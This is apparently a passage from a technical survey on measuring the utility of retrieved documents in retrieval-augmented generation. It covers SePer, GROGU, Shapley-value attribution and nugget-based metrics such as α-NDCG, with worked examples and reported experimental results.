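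When the aim is to supply evidence, a better test is to change the document and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a company's policy allows refunds for 30 days, which the assistant would have guessed anyway. If the tester changes the document to 14 days, an assistant that relies on it will answer 14. The survey describes a study, CounterMem, that removes the retrieved evidence or replaces it with contradictory evidence while keeping everything else fixed.

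A reader that follows its documents this closely will also follow wrong ones. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) took questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly by itself and added retrieved context. Accuracy stayed above 83% in five test settings but fell to between 20% and 49% in six others. The metric should count these losses if the developer wants retrieval to add knowledge. If the developer wants the model to use its sources faithfully, some of the losses come from the model correctly following bad documents, and the collection or the retriever is at fault.

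### From a yes-or-no answer to a probability

Checking one answer with documents and one without is a coarse way to measure added knowledge. A passage that raises the reader's chance of answering correctly from 5% to 45% may leave its most likely answer unchanged, and so get a utility of 0. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measure the chance itself. They call the probability that a reader assigns to the correct answer its belief, and define the utility of documents $D$ for reader $M$ as the change in that belief:

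$$U(M, D) = P_M(a^* \mid q, D) - P_M(a^* \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a^*$ the reference answer. Nobody can read this probability directly off the model, because a model assigns probabilities to strings of words and many strings express the same answer. Dai and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling:

1. Have the reader answer the question about ten times, with some randomness, and record the probability of each answer's wording.
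2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, according to a small model trained to recognise entailment.
3. Find the groups that mean the same as the reference answer, and add up their probabilities. The total is the SePer score.
4. Repeat with the documents in the prompt, and subtract the earlier score from the new one. The difference is ΔSePer.

The invented example below uses the question about *The Great Gatsby*, with Long Island as the reference answer. The last column gives the yes-or-no utility for a reader that always returns its most probable answer.

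| Passage in the prompt | Long Island | Chicago | Boston | ΔSePer | Yes-or-no utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | – | – |
| States the setting | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.50 | +1 |
| Hints at the setting | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Misleads towards Chicago | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0 |

The yes-or-no formula can't separate the last two passages, one of which helps and the other of which harms.

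SePer is short for semantic perplexity. When there is one correct answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability of that answer, so it falls from 5 to about 1.4 in the second row. Dai and colleagues report the probability itself, so a higher score is better.

The grouping step comes from semantic entropy, a method for detecting invented answers. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical version that draws ten samples and groups them by entailment. Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore has very low semantic entropy, but its SePer score is 0.

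The published algorithm adds the raw probabilities of the sampled answers. These can total more than 1 when the reader gives the same answer more than once, so anyone implementing the algorithm has to rescale them. When a question has several accepted answers, the formula averages over them. This is harmless if they are different names for one thing, but if the question has two distinct correct answers, a reader that always gives one of them scores only 0.5.

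A softer version skips the grouping and instead weights each sampled answer by how strongly it entails the reference. It performed slightly better in all of Dai and colleagues' tests.

In one of their examples, the reader is asked whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion, both in Istanbul, are in the same neighbourhood. The correct answer is no. Without a relevant passage, the reader answered yes ten times out of ten. It answered no twice with only the passage about the mosque and three times with only the passage about the mansion, for ΔSePer scores of 0.10 and 0.15. With both passages, it answered no seven times and the score was 0.70. An evaluation based on the most common answer would have given each passage alone a 0, missing the smaller shifts that the graded score detected.

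Dai and colleagues see this as a response to partial information. It may also have another explanation, at least for yes-or-no questions. If a reader is certain of the wrong answer, anything that makes it less certain increases its belief in the right one, even a passage that is irrelevant to the question. Scoring a few random passages for the same question would separate the two explanations. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that SePer does not correct for what a random selection would achieve. Subtracting the closed-book score removes only what the reader knew beforehand.

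### What the validation of SePer tested

Dai and colleagues first tested the entailment model alone, on answers that people had compared with reference answers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 91% to 99% across ten sets of answers, versus 93% to 99% for GPT-4 and 85% to 95% for simple string matching.

They then tested whether ΔSePer agrees with the true utility of passages for Llama-2-7B. Nobody had measured true utility, so they derived it from human labels. For single-step questions, a passage scored 1 if annotators had marked it positive and 0 if they had marked it negative. For questions that need several steps, each correct passage got an equal share, such as 1/2 for a two-step question. They removed the questions Llama-2-7B could answer alone, because a positive passage adds nothing when the model already knows the answer.

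The table gives the Pearson correlation with these labels for the softer version of ΔSePer and for three alternatives. Dai and colleagues computed each alternative as the difference between its values with and without the passage, using ten sampled answers. ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference, and entropy measures the reader's uncertainty.

| Dataset | Exact match | ROUGE | Entropy | ΔSePer |
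|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.454 | 0.691 | 0.431 | 0.769 |
| MS MARCO | 0.197 | 0.443 | 0.142 | 0.533 |
| SQuAD | 0.422 | 0.808 | 0.557 | 0.905 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several steps) | 0.307 | 0.482 | 0.226 | 0.584 |
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 0.392 | 0.578 | 0.276 | 0.660 |
| IIRC (several steps) | 0.303 | 0.399 | 0.292 | 0.461 |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 0.298 | 0.489 | 0.203 | 0.559 |

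ΔSePer has the highest correlation on every dataset, but its lead over ROUGE is only 0.06 to 0.10. Most of the agreement therefore comes from sampling several answers and scoring them leniently, which doesn't require an entailment model. Exact match probably correlates poorly because a chat model tends to answer in full sentences.

These numbers are limited evidence because the test rewards agreement with human relevance judgments, the standard that reader-based metrics are meant to improve on. ΔSePer's advantage over a relevance label should be that it detects when a particular reader can't use a relevant passage. But the test gives such a passage a true utility of 1 because a person marked it as positive, so a metric that correctly scored it 0 would lose points.

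The experiment also keeps only questions that Llama-2-7B fails by itself, so the model's initial belief in the right answer is presumably close to 0 for most of them. Subtracting this belief changes little, so the experiment hardly tests the subtraction. It also doesn't test for harm, because a belief near 0 can hardly fall and no passage has a true utility below 0.

For the same reasons, the 0.77 on Natural Questions isn't comparable with the correlations for eRAG and UDCG. Those metrics were tested on how well they predict the quality of answers from whole lists, whereas ΔSePer was tested against labels on passages.

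The score is reasonably stable. Using 10 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlations by less than 1%, and the standard deviation of SePer over five repeated runs was about 0.05. A difference that large between two lists for one question may be due to chance, but averages over hundreds of questions are much steadier. Seven entailment models with 86 million to 1.3 billion parameters gave similar scores, with correlations above 0.85 on single-step questions and above 0.7 on the rest.

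### Three properties of utility

Dai and colleagues derive their definition from three properties that they think any measure of retrieval utility should have. Utility should depend on both the documents and the reader. It should be zero if the documents are irrelevant or the reader can already answer the question. For a reader that needs information, it should rise with the documents' relevance.

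The definition has the first property, since both probabilities come from a particular reader. Zhang and colleagues found that readers do worse with passages chosen for a different model, which is a good reason to want this property.

The second property conflicts with the evidence on distractors. Dai and colleagues' proof for irrelevant documents assumes that such a document leaves the probability of the right answer unchanged, which is what the proof needs to show. In Amiraz and colleagues' experiments, distracting passages that contained no answer still lowered accuracy. The proof for known answers is also incomplete. It relies on the fact that a probability of 1 can't rise, which rules out positive utility but not negative utility.

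Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) give an example of negative utility in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Without documents, Llama-3-8B correctly answered that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar had won the most MVP (most valuable player) awards in the NBA. When the prompt included a relevant passage that described a player who had won the award "a record six times" but did not name him, the model no longer answered correctly.

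Dai and colleagues' own benchmark shows the same effect on a larger scale. The table gives the average ΔSePer on Natural Questions for readers of three sizes.

| Retriever | Passages | 7B reader | 13B reader | 70B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | −0.074 | −0.118 | −0.137 |
| BM25 | 10 | +0.053 | +0.042 | +0.021 |
| E5 (matches by meaning) | 1 | +0.148 | +0.100 | +0.071 |
| E5 (matches by meaning) | 10 | +0.204 | +0.176 | +0.137 |

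BM25's single passage was the right one for only about a quarter of the questions. Even so, average utility would be above zero if relevant passages helped and irrelevant ones had no effect. It is below zero for all three readers, so some passages must have done harm. The largest reader lost the most, but its belief in the right answer also had the furthest to fall, since it started at 0.48 closed-book against 0.36 for the smallest. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues report negative utility on several other datasets, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose questions the model can often answer from memory.

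Irrelevant text has close to zero utility on average in some settings. When Tian and colleagues (2025) filled the prompt with passages that assessors had judged irrelevant, answer quality changed by between −3.6% and +1.4% and fell in 12 of 16 settings, whereas relevant passages raised it by 10% to 17%. They measured quality by the answer's similarity to the documents judged relevant, a coarse measure that may miss a wrong name in an otherwise similar sentence.

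The third property holds only for readers that can use what they receive, which Dai and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof. That assumption doesn't always hold: a small Qwen model couldn't use the *Balamory* table, although Phi-4 could. Tian and colleagues found only a small positive correlation between a list's NDCG and its utility, and the correlation shrank as the lists grew.

The formula gives negative scores when documents mislead the language model, so it describes utility better than the properties it was meant to satisfy.

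### Confidence without a reference answer

SePer needs a reference answer for every question, which a company searching its own documents rarely has. GROGU (Grounding Generation Utility), the score Hua and colleagues used to choose between document layouts, needs no reference answers because it measures how confident the reader model is in whatever answer it gives.

The measure of confidence is token entropy. At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy is

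$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Lower entropy means the model is more confident about the next token. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 when the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 0.33 when it gives one token 0.9 and the other 0.1.

Averaging entropy over the whole answer can mislead. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, the question is who hosted the television programme *They Think It's All Over*. Given a passage that lacked the answer, the model wrongly wrote that Jonathan Ross hosted "They Think It's All Over", with an average entropy of 0.466. Given the right passage, it correctly wrote "Nick Hancock, followed by Lee Mack", with an average of 0.569. The wrong answer looks more confident because it repeats the programme's title, and copying words from the question involves little uncertainty.

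GROGU therefore uses only the key tokens. The reader first writes its answer with the documents in the prompt. The developer then runs the same answer through the model without the documents, and counts a token as key if its entropy differs between the two runs by more than a threshold:

$$\big|H(y_i \mid q, D) - H(y_i \mid q)\big| > \alpha$$

Hua and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05. If no token passes, they use the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. The reader's confidence is the negative of the key tokens' average entropy. In the example, the wrong answer's entropy rises to 1.024 and the right one's stays at 0.569, so the right passage now gets the higher confidence.

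The full GROGU score is the confidence with documents minus the confidence of the closed-book answer. Hua and colleagues drop the second term because it is the same for every list they compare on a question. Their experiments therefore test whether GROGU can rank documents for one question, but not whether it can show that retrieval was unnecessary.

The first experiment compared the passage that contains the answer with a distractor, the highest-ranked passage without the answer. The table shows how often GROGU rated the correct passage above the distractor, with chance at 50%.

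| Reader | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.9% | 84.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 75.9% | 85.5% |

For roughly one question in five on Natural Questions, the reader was more confident with a passage that lacked the answer. The two smaller readers were more confident with the correct passage than with a random one 83% to 96% of the time. Selecting key tokens helped Phi-4 most, improving on the plain average by up to 7 points, but made little difference for the 32-billion-parameter models.

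A harder test reused the lists from the experiment with random filler passages, but only for questions where one list led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. GROGU gave the higher score to the list that led to the right answer on 66.0% of these questions with Phi-4 and 68.8% with Qwen-2.5-7B (Kendall's tau of 0.32 and 0.38). Tau was lower for the two 32-billion-parameter readers, at 0.29 and 0.19.

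Hua and colleagues compare GROGU with the retriever's relevance scores, a weak baseline that always favoured the retrieved passages and got a tau below −0.5. GROGU found some signal on individual questions, but a rule that always chose the list with random filler would have done better, choosing correctly for 76% of Phi-4's questions and 78% of Qwen's.

GROGU also depends on the model that computes it, as the layout experiment with the two smaller readers showed. Among the larger readers, Olmo answered 66.2% correctly with its own preferred layouts, 64.9% with Qwen's and 63.8% with random ones. Compared with random layouts, Qwen scored only 0.9 points higher with its own choices and 0.3 points lower with Olmo's. This test varied only the position of the correct passage among ten, so it doesn't show whether the models would disagree about which passages to retrieve.

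### When confidence and correctness part

GROGU is least reliable for the hard distractors that cause the most wrong answers, because misleading passages tend to make the reader model confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a passage convinces the reader that a song comes from *Smokey and the Bandit II* when it comes from another film. The reader's entropy falls, so GROGU rises, while ΔSePer falls because the probability of the right answer drops.

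Refusals could cause the opposite problem. If the prompt tells the reader to abstain when the documents lack the answer, and the reader is confident that the answer is missing, it will write its refusal with low entropy. A useless list of documents could then get a high score. A developer can guard against this by setting refusals aside before comparing scores.

Dai and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a reference answer helps. In their tests, the reduction in the reader's entropy, which needs no reference answer, correlated with the utility labels at 0.14 to 0.56, compared with 0.46 to 0.91 for ΔSePer. They computed entropy over the full answer, so GROGU, which uses key tokens, might do somewhat better.

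Other confidence measures don't easily solve this problem. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* tested several families of them on open-ended questions, and no family was best at both calibration and ranking right answers above wrong ones. Calibration means, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ranking matters more for choosing between lists.

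If reference answers exist, there is little reason to prefer GROGU to ΔSePer. Without them, GROGU is usable for sorting large numbers of lists when individual mistakes cancel out or do little damage, as when Hua and colleagues used it to choose training data for a model that rewrites search queries.

### Predicting utility from several signals

Confidence is one of several signals available without a reference answer. In their 2026 paper, Tian and colleagues combined it with others to predict two quantities for each question: the quality of the reader's answer, and the utility of the documents, meaning the answer's quality minus that of the closed-book answer. Quality here is word overlap with the reference. The signals come from three sources:

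- The retrieval signals estimate whether the search went well. One is the score of the top document, and another is how tightly the query and the retrieved documents cluster in the retriever's numerical representation of meaning.
- The reader signals are the perplexity of the documents given the question, meaning how surprising the model finds their text, and the perplexity of the answer it writes.
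- The document signals are readability formulas designed for human readers and a model that rates a passage's quality without seeing the question.

Tian and colleagues fit a linear regression on 8,757 Natural Questions items to weight the signals, then tested it on another 3,610. The reader was Llama-3-8B with two retrieved documents. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual values for three retrieval systems.

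| Signals | Utility: BM25 | Utility: BM25 + reranker | Utility: E5 | Quality: BM25 | Quality: BM25 + reranker | Quality: E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| All signals available before the answer | 0.238 | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.295 | 0.325 | 0.309 |
| Perplexity of the answer only | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.147 | 0.304 | 0.258 | 0.287 |
| All signals | 0.254 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.386 | 0.397 |

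Utility is harder to predict than answer quality in every column, and the gap is widest for the reader's confidence in its answer. That confidence is somewhat informative about whether the answer is right, but much less so about whether the documents are the reason. This is further evidence against using the reader's confidence with documents to measure utility.

Tian and colleagues say the gap arises because utility also depends on how the documents interact with what the model already knows. Their signals may also contribute to the gap, because none of them comes from a closed-book run, in which the model answers without documents. The model's confidence in that answer would be an obvious signal to add and would require only one short generation per question.

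A correlation of 0.25 is too weak to decide, question by question, whether to use the retrieved documents, and Tian and colleagues say such uses need more precise predictions. They tested only one reader and one dataset. As the list grew from two to ten documents, the signals available before the model answered became less accurate, while the perplexity of the answer became more accurate. With ten documents, the combined prediction was barely better than the perplexity of the answer alone.

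## Scoring a set of documents rather than its members

eRAG and UDCG both run the reader on one passage at a time, so they miss how passages complement or repeat each other. Some researchers therefore run the reader on different subsets of the list and work out how much each passage contributed. Others leave the reader out. They record which facts each document contains and reward a list for the number of different facts it supplies.

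### Halves and copies

Suppose the question is again where *The Great Gatsby* is set, the reader doesn't know, and the retriever returns two passages. Each might hold half of the answer, with one placing the novel in West Egg and the other explaining that West Egg is a village on Long Island. Or each might state the whole answer. Let $v(S)$ be the quality of the reader's answer with the set of passages $S$ in its prompt, minus the quality of its closed-book answer. Either pair has a $v$ of 1, but three common ways of scoring individual passages give different values for how much each one contributed.

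| The two passages | Score alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds half of the answer | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Each holds the whole answer | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

The score alone is the single-passage utility, $v(\{i\})$. Leave-one-out measures how much worse the answer gets when the developer removes passage $i$ from the full list $D$:

$$LOO_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

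The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Add the passages to the prompt one at a time in a random order, and note how much each raises $v$ when it joins. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For a list of $n$ passages,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

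With the halves, the second passage added raises $v$ from 0 to 1, and each passage is second in half of the orders. With the copies, the first passage added raises $v$ from 0 to 1.

In both rows, only the Shapley values add up to 1, which is what the two passages achieved together. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists this as one of four properties that only Shapley values have in combination. The other three are that interchangeable passages get equal scores, that a passage that never changes $v$ gets a score of 0, and that if the developer adds two measures of quality together, each passage's score is the sum of its scores under the two measures.

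Shapley values can't improve a comparison between two retrievers, because their sum over a list is the list's end-to-end score minus the closed-book score, which a developer can get from two runs of the reader. The values are useful for dividing credit within a list, for example to train a retriever or to pay the people who wrote the documents.

Leave-one-out can be badly wrong about redundant passages. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, describe a list in which A and B have the same good content and C is worthless. All three get a leave-one-out score of 0, because removing any one of them leaves the good content in the list. Dropping every passage with that score would leave nothing.

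A slightly longer list causes problems for all three scores. Suppose the retriever returns two passages that place the novel in West Egg and one that places West Egg on Long Island.

| Passage | Score alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel is set in West Egg | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Novel is set in West Egg (copy) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| West Egg is on Long Island | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The reader needs the West Egg fact as much as the Long Island fact, but the passages that supply it score 0 alone and 0 under leave-one-out, like an irrelevant passage. The Shapley value gives each of them ⅙, but it would have given the first one ½ if the retriever hadn't also returned the copy. A passage's score can therefore fall by two-thirds even though its text and the question haven't changed.

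### What subset scores cost

Leave-one-out runs the reader once on the full list and once with each passage removed. Exact Shapley values need a run on every subset of the list. Since most of these prompts contain many passages, the total amount of text grows faster than the number of runs as the list gets longer.

| Passages in the list | Leave-one-out: runs | Leave-one-out: passages read | Exact Shapley: runs | Exact Shapley: passages read |
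|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 25 | 32 | 80 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 21 | 400 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

Scoring each passage alone requires reading it once. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values to compare what the retriever ranked highly with what the reader used, and notes that computing these values exactly is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

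For longer lists, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how much accuracy this loses. They took 100 questions from each of two datasets and gave the reader ten documents per question: five that could contribute to the answer, four on the same topic that couldn't, and one irrelevant one. For each question, they searched all combinations to find the *k* documents that lowered $v$ the most when removed together. They counted how many of those *k* were among each method's top *k*. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model that predicts $v$ from which documents are present and uses its coefficients as scores. The last row follows from the set-up.

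| Method | Reader runs | Overlap, *k* = 2 | Overlap, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 subsets | 100 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Kernel SHAP, 32 subsets | 32 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Choosing at random | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out was only slightly better than chance at finding the five most important documents out of ten. With five useful documents in the prompt, removing any one probably changed little. Kernel SHAP needed about three times as many runs and recovered most of the exact method's accuracy, so it is the better choice when redundancy is likely.

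In this experiment $v$ was the log-probability that the reader assigns to its own original answer, whether or not that answer was right. A passage that misled the reader would therefore get a high score. This measure is suitable for explaining an answer, but judging retrievers requires a measure of correctness, such as the probability of the reference answer.

Nematov and colleagues also invented questions about fictional places, so that the reader couldn't answer from memory. One question is about the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document names Lyra Vael as the most popular actor, another gives her salary, and the other eight don't help. Every method, including exact Shapley, scored the salary document much higher than the one identifying her as the most popular actor. They treat this as a failure because the answer depends on both documents. But the reader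 may be guessing. If only one document mentions a salary, a reader may well repeat that figure without knowing who the most popular actor is. The salary document would then have a high $v$ alone, and the Shapley value would correctly describe this reader. The *Gatsby* example assigns zeros to the halves on the assumption that the reader never guesses this way.

They ran a similar test with near-identical documents, and the copy that came first in the prompt always got the higher score. They conclude that scores alone can't distinguish two documents that complement each other from two that repeat each other, because in both cases one document scores high and the other slightly lower.

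Scores are also noisy when a language model judges long answers. Patel and colleagues found two answers that human readers would consider equivalent, but their judge gave them average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are both calculated from differences between such scores, so a change in an answer's wording can be mistaken for a document's contribution.

### Choosing passages and paying for them

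Leave-one-out can still pick good passages if the developer deals with redundancy separately. In *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) remove passages with duplicate meaning, compute a leave-one-out score (the "contextual influence value") for each of the rest, and keep those with a positive score. The score is based on the probability of the reference answer, which a working system would not have, so the results in the table are an upper limit that no such system could reach. The reader model is Llama 3 8B. The results are measured by exact match for Natural Questions, word overlap for the two multi-step datasets and accuracy for FEVER.

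| Dataset | Retrieved passages | Passages with positive leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several steps) | 24.4 | 30.7 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 90.8 | 94.6 |

About 80% of the passages scored close to zero. These include both passages that contribute nothing and passages whose content also appears in others on the list, and the score can't distinguish them.

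*Uplift-RAG* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines uplift as the single-passage utility, so it also misses complementary documents. This seems to matter little on simple factual questions. Using true uplift to choose documents raised the exact match of Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions from 36.0% to 51.9%, a larger gain than Deng and colleagues got with the same reader model and retriever. The comparison is loose, because Qu and colleagues chose documents by the same kind of measure that scored the final answers, while Deng and colleagues used probabilities. But one passage is usually enough to answer a simple factual question, so the datasets hardly test whether a method can handle combinations of documents.

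*UpliftMem* (2026) directly compares set and individual scoring on a related task, choosing which stored memories an AI agent should see. It reports that a selector trained on the uplift of whole sets did 5.7 points better on average than a version that scored each memory independently. The gap was widest on questions where the evidence conflicted (84.9% against 73.0%) and under two points on a test of choosing memories that were still valid.

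Some researchers who want AI search services to pay the people whose documents they use have proposed dividing the payment by Shapley values. Ye and Yoganarasimhan applied these values to summaries of Amazon reviews. Each query had eight reviews and so needed 255 summaries, one for each combination of reviews. An equal split of the payment differed from the Shapley split by more than 150% on average. A split based on the retriever's relevance scores differed by more than 30%, partly because it pays for every copy of the same information. To reduce the number of summaries, their method groups similar reviews, treats each group as one document and shares its value equally among the members.

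Patel and colleagues avoid rerunning the reader altogether. A language model splits the finished answer into key points $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and scores how well each source $i$ supports each point $j$, giving $v_{ij}$. The value of a set of sources is then

$$v(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{ij}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of point $j$. A second source that supports a point less well than the best one adds nothing. This form makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.4 and 1.0, they share the first 0.4 equally and the stronger source gets the remaining 0.6, which makes 0.2 and 0.8. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the sources with the highest scores closely matched the ones that human annotators had marked as relevant (a Jaccard overlap of 0.88), and the method used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values needed.

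The key points come from the system's answer, so a fact the answer left out has no weight and a false statement counts as a point. A developer with a list of the facts that a good answer should contain can use the same idea to judge a retriever.

### Nuggets and the metrics built on them

Such facts are called nuggets. *A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems* (2024) gives the common definition, "the smallest portion of text that constitutes relevant information in and of itself". Traditionally, a person lists the nuggets for a query and other people mark which documents contain them, but language models now often do the marking.

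Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, introduced nuggets into the scoring of ranked lists. They objected that MAP and NDCG treat each document's relevance as independent of the other documents returned. In one TREC collection of US government web pages, more than 17% of the documents were essentially duplicates, and a retriever could score well on both metrics by returning several copies of the same relevant page.

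Their example is a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)", for which TREC had six questions, such as the name of the company's private island. BM25 returned documents that answered five of the six, and these five can serve as nuggets. Document a answers two questions, e answers two different ones, and only g names the island. Documents b and c repeat a single answer that a already gives.

Subtopic recall is the share of the nuggets that appear at least once in the top *k* documents. *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark for retrieval from technical documents, calls this coverage. Subtopic recall differs from ordinary recall, which counts every retrieved document with at least one nugget and so rises even when a document only repeats nuggets already found.

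α-NDCG also takes account of rank and of repetition. Let $rel_{rj}$ be 1 if the document at rank $r$ contains nugget $j$, and let $C_j(r-1)$ be the number of higher-ranked documents that contain it. The gain at rank $r$ is

$$G(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} rel_{rj}\,(1-\alpha)^{C_j(r-1)}$$

and the metric discounts and normalises the gains in the same way as NDCG:

$$\alpha\text{-}DCG@k = \sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{G(r)}{\log_2(r+1)} \qquad\qquad \alpha\text{-}NDCG@k = \frac{\alpha\text{-}DCG@k}{\alpha\text{-}IDCG@k}$$

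*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) gives a version in which nuggets can have different weights. $\alpha$ is usually 0.5, so a nugget is worth 1 the first time it appears, ½ the second and ¼ the third. Finding the best possible list would mean trying every ordering, so evaluators approximate it greedily, choosing the document with the highest gain at each rank.

For the list a, b, c, the gains are 2, ½ and ¼, because b and c repeat a nugget from a. The α-DCG is 2 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.25/2 = 2.44. The greedy ideal list is a, e, g, with gains of 2, 2 and 1 and an α-DCG of 3.76, so the α-NDCG of a, b, c is 2.44/3.76 = 0.65. The table compares three lists. In its NDCG column, a document's grade is the number of questions it answers.

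| Top three documents | Precision | NDCG | Subtopic recall | α-NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| a, e, b | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| a, e, g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every document in these lists is relevant, so precision is perfect. Graded NDCG gives more weight to documents that answer more questions, but it doesn't distinguish b, which repeats an answer, from g, which adds one.

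In the derivation by Clarke and colleagues, $\alpha$ is the probability that a document actually contains a nugget that an assessor found in it. The factor $(1-\alpha)^{C}$ is then the probability that all $C$ earlier documents failed to supply the nugget, in which case the user still needs it. This also fits a language model, which sometimes can't use a passage that states the answer. A second copy in a different format can help if the model can't use the first. Subtopic recall gives no credit for the second copy, as *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (2018) points out, because it counts only the first relevant document for each nugget.

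### Testing coverage against finished answers

Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these coverage metrics predict the quality of long answers better than relevance does. Their paper, *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage*, is different from the *Beyond Relevance* by Zhang, Tang and colleagues.

They used two text collections. TREC NeuCLIR 2024 has more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and 19 paragraph-long requests for reports, each including a description of the user. TREC RAG 2024 has 55 short questions, such as why trade-offs matter to the success of a business. For each collection they built 15 retrieval stacks by running each of five search methods, including BM25, without a reranker and with each of two rerankers.

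Each stack supplied documents to several pipelines, all with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the reader and a budget of 50 documents:

- GPT-Researcher with one query searches for the user's request as written.
- GPT-Researcher with three queries adds two that the model writes.
- Bullet List has the model write ten queries, takes five documents for each, extracts facts and groups them.
- LangGraph searches repeatedly, looking for gaps in what it has found before it writes and revises a report. It ran only on the report requests.

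The outcome is nugget coverage, the share of nuggets that appear in the answer with a citation to a supporting document. The table shows the query-level Pearson correlation between nugget coverage and each retrieval metric over the top 20 documents. The relevance labels come from TREC assessors.

| Metric | Reports: one query | Reports: three queries | Reports: Bullet List | Reports: LangGraph | Short questions: one query | Short questions: three queries | Short questions: Bullet List |
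|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-NDCG | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| NDCG, nugget labels | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| NDCG, relevance labels | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The two NDCG rows use the same kind of formula with different labels, so comparing them shows how much the labels matter. On report requests with one query, nugget labels raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.43, and α-NDCG's penalty for repetition raises it further to 0.56. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from changing the labels. The NeuCLIR assessors had even judged how useful a document would be for writing a report, but without considering its individual facts.

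On short questions, relevance labels predict answers nearly as well as α-NDCG, and better than NDCG with nugget labels in all three pipelines. Only α-NDCG therefore supports the claim by Samuel and colleagues that coverage metrics consistently predict answers better. They suggest that a single very relevant document often answers a short question, so coverage adds little.

Some of the apparent failure of classical metrics on complex requests therefore comes from their labels. Better labels can fix that part without running the reader, but they can't fix the rest. A nugget label doesn't depend on the reader, so it gives full credit for a fact in a format the reader can't use. It also gives a misleading passage the same 0 as a harmless one.

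The coverage metrics also have a built-in advantage, because the same nuggets are used to score the documents and the answers. The citation rule adds to this advantage, since a fact in the answer counts only if the system retrieved a document that supports it. A second automatic evaluator, MiRAGE, does not apply that rule. On report requests with one query, the system-level correlation for α-NDCG was 0.81 with the first evaluator. With MiRAGE it was 0.68, about the same as the 0.69 for relevance NDCG.

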